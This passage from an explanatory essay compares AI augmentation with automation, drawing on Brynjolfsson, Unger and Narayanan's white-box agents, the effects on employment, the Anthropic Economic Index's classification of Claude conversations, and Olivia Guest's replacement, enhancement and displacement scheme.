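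First, merely replacing human labor with machines limits the possible gains. Brynjolfsson imagined that someone in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics for very little labor, but no vaccines or airplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before.

The second problem is power. People whose work complements a machine are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of the income it generates. If a machine replaces them, they lose that bargaining power and may lose political influence with it. They could then find it hard to change the arrangement, which is why Brynjolfsson called it a trap. He thought technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all had too strong an incentive to automate. For example, the United States taxes income from labor more heavily than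 income from capital, so a company may choose a machine even when a worker would do the job for slightly less before tax.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, proposed research that would make AI a better collaborator. Gabriel Unger is an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. They accept that automation is sometimes good but argue that too much AI research pursues it, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science. They also write that a small but growing number of businesses have become interested in collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation.

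One of their proposals is the white-box agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works. Developers usually judge today's agents by the final result. Suppose an agent estimates that a new hospital will cost $400 million. If it gives only the total, a planner can do little except accept or reject it. If it also shows the price it assumed for steel, a planner who knows the price is out of date can correct it and let the agent continue.

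The main obstacle is a lack of training data. Programmers have left public records of how they changed their code step by step, but most professions have nothing similar. A thousand finished Renaissance paintings, for example, do not include the sketches and revisions behind them. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which companies trained coding agents to produce machine code directly. Programmers could not easily read or alter that code, and the agents would probably replace programmers. Unger and Narayanan want to give other professions the equivalent of readable source code.

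The same records could also train an agent to work alone, and Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting them for that purpose. The choices people made in Loom posed a similar problem for Cyborgism.

Their second proposal is to make agents faster. They point out that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would no longer be having a conversation, and at best you would be delegating. Engelbart also wanted computers to respond quickly enough to keep up with their users' thinking.

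Speed will not help much where the person is the slow part. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even the company's nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. White-box agents would give them still more to read. To be practical, such agents would need something like Engelbart's changeable views, which would let a person see the doubtful assumption about steel without reading every other step.

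### Who gains and who loses

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb responded to Brynjolfsson in "The Turing Transformation" (2023). They argued that automating one task can make people's other skills more valuable, so the effect on workers depends largely on whose task is automated.

London's taxi drivers had to memorize thousands of streets, and navigation apps automated this part of the work. Many people who could drive but did not know the streets could then carry passengers for a living. The apps augmented these newcomers and made the established drivers' years of study worth less.

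Augmentation can also cost people their jobs, as a simple calculation shows:

workers needed = amount of work customers will buy / amount each worker can do

If a company sells 120 reports a week and each writer finishes 10, it needs 12 writers. If AI helps each writer finish 15, the company needs only 8 writers, and would have to sell 180 reports a week to keep all 12. If sales stay the same, the 8 who remain may do better and more interesting work, but augmenting them has eliminated 4 jobs.

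Companies may make this adjustment by hiring fewer people. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that output per person rose as agents spread, while junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Hiring managers also put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise. AI may therefore be augmenting experienced workers while reducing opportunities for people who would have joined them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because neither study can show whom these companies would have hired without AI.

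A supporter of Brynjolfsson could reply that he wanted AI to make new kinds of goods and services possible, and that these would create work for the four writers. This is a good reply for the economy as a whole, but the new work may require skills the writers lack.

Another objection is that once a machine is stronger than a person, as happened in chess, keeping the person involved may add little or even make the result worse. But The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* points out that a tool meant to automate a task makes a bad collaborator if it fails to do so. It may need an expert to step in during rare emergencies while giving that expert little to do the rest of the time. A machine that is better on average can still be a poor choice if people must handle its worst failures. This reply no longer works if the machine becomes reliable enough that no one has to step in.

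Brynjolfsson's argument about power would still apply, because it concerns who receives the income rather than who does the better work. But a government could protect people's income by letting machines do the work and sharing the proceeds through taxes, without keeping people in jobs where they add nothing. Brynjolfsson worries that people without economic power might not be able to make a government do this. This part of the disagreement is about politics, so better evidence about AI would not settle it.

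People who use AI often want it both to augment their work and to automate it. In June 2026 Anthropic published a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted meaningful work with AI or new opportunities from it, and just over half wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. The people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. The sample is not representative, and people who already like AI may be more willing to delegate to it.

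### Counting augmentation and automation

The largest attempt to measure the two is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude that began in early 2025. An automated system sorts a sample of anonymized conversations into five patterns. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) defines them roughly as follows:

| Pattern | What the user does | Class |
|---|---|---|
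| Directive | Gives Claude a task to complete with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Gives Claude a task and supplies feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on the user's own work | Augmentation |

In the first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), 57 percent of conversations counted as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Later reports leave a few percent of conversations in neither class. In *Economic primitives*, the edition of January 2026, Anthropic gave figures for three months on Claude.ai, its website for individual users. The August totals below follow from the changes it reported between August and November:

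| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | About 47% | About 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Augmentation's share reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The main text of the June 2026 edition includes no newer overall share. Anthropic judged in January that the underlying trend was still toward automation, because automation's share remained higher than a year earlier. It also suggested that new features, such as memory across conversations, might have contributed to the shift back toward augmentation. The trend is uncertain because there are so few measurements, with a large swing in the middle.

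The result depends heavily on how researchers classify feedback loops. Many of these are debugging sessions in which a person runs Claude's code, copies the error message back and tries again. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them as augmentation, which it reports made up 78.7 percent of the interactions it analyzed. Feedback loops accounted for 32.5 percentage points of that. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts them as automation, the augmentation share would fall to 46.2 percent and automation would be in the majority.

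Researchers lose more information when they need a single label for each task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each task as automation or augmentation, depending on which makes up the larger share of Claude use for that task. Preparing and grading tests counts as automation, by 62 percent to 36. Another task counts as augmentation by 48.23 percent to 47.87, although people use Claude for it in both ways about equally often.

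The shares are also weak evidence about jobs. Fewer than half of the Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were about work, since 35 percent were personal and 19 percent were coursework. A conversation also cannot show whether the user's employer has stopped hiring. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) nevertheless took the January edition to mean that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work.

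Some work has moved out of the Claude.ai figures. In *Learning curves*, the edition of March 2026, Anthropic reported that coding was moving from collaborative chats to more automated use through its API, the interface that lets other software call Claude. When a programmer who used to discuss each error in a chat starts giving the whole repair to an agent, the chat disappears from the Claude.ai figures. Anthropic later found a similar difference in writing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced an article or blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code took one human prompt. (Cowork is another of Anthropic's products.)

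The deeper difference is that the Index classifies individual exchanges, while Engelbart considered the whole arrangement between person and computer. When Engelbart's architect asks the computer for the distance between two spots, the Index would count that exchange as automation because it is directive. Engelbart called the whole arrangement augmentation because the measurement helps the architect understand the site and design a better building. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* acknowledges that automating simple tasks can enhance people's abilities within work that they direct.

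The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. If a student asks Claude to explain a poem and copies the explanation into an essay, the Index counts the conversation as learning, a form of augmentation. By Engelbart's definition, the student has gained little unless they now understand the poem better.

### Guest's classification

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest classifies technologies by their effect on the people who use them. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, defines AI very broadly, as a relationship in which an artifact appears to do some human cognitive work. Even an abacus can qualify. She then asks whether the artifact replaces, enhances or displaces that work:

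| | Replacement | Enhancement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's judgment | Neutral | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Usual effect on people's thinking | None | They gain new skills | They lose skills |
| How far it hides other people's labor | Very little | Possibly | As much as possible |
| Example | A calculator, for an adult who knows arithmetic | An abacus | A calculator, for a child who has not learned to add |

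The categories can overlap. Guest lists the adult with the calculator as replacement in her table, but in her text she calls this case "likely enhancement" because the adult keeps all their skills and works faster.

Guest's approach captures a difference between users that the Index misses. If an accountant and a child each ask Claude to add up a column of figures, the Index counts both requests as automation. Under Guest's approach, the accountant's request is probably replacement, because the accountant can already add. The child's request is displacement if it takes the place of learning to add.

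She is more pessimistic about chatbots. She thinks people who use them typically contribute little more than a prompt, which reduces their chance to learn. The experiments on learning to program only partly support her view, because how much beginners learned varied with how they used the AI. Whether a chatbot augments or automates can therefore differ from one user to another.

Guest's judgments can also obscure a mixed result. She classifies the digital computer as displacing the people who once did calculations by hand, and illustrates this with a photograph of NASA's human computers that includes Dorothy Vaughan. The computer made their skill at hand calculation less valuable, but it also gave them a reason to learn programming. Vaughan did so and taught her colleagues.

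Enhancement is the category closest to Engelbart's augmentation, but the two are not the same. Suppose an engineer uses a calculator and neither gains nor loses skill at arithmetic. This would fall under replacement in Guest's table and be rated neutral. Engelbart would call the same use augmentation if the time saved let the engineer compare twenty bridge designs instead of two and so understand the problem better.
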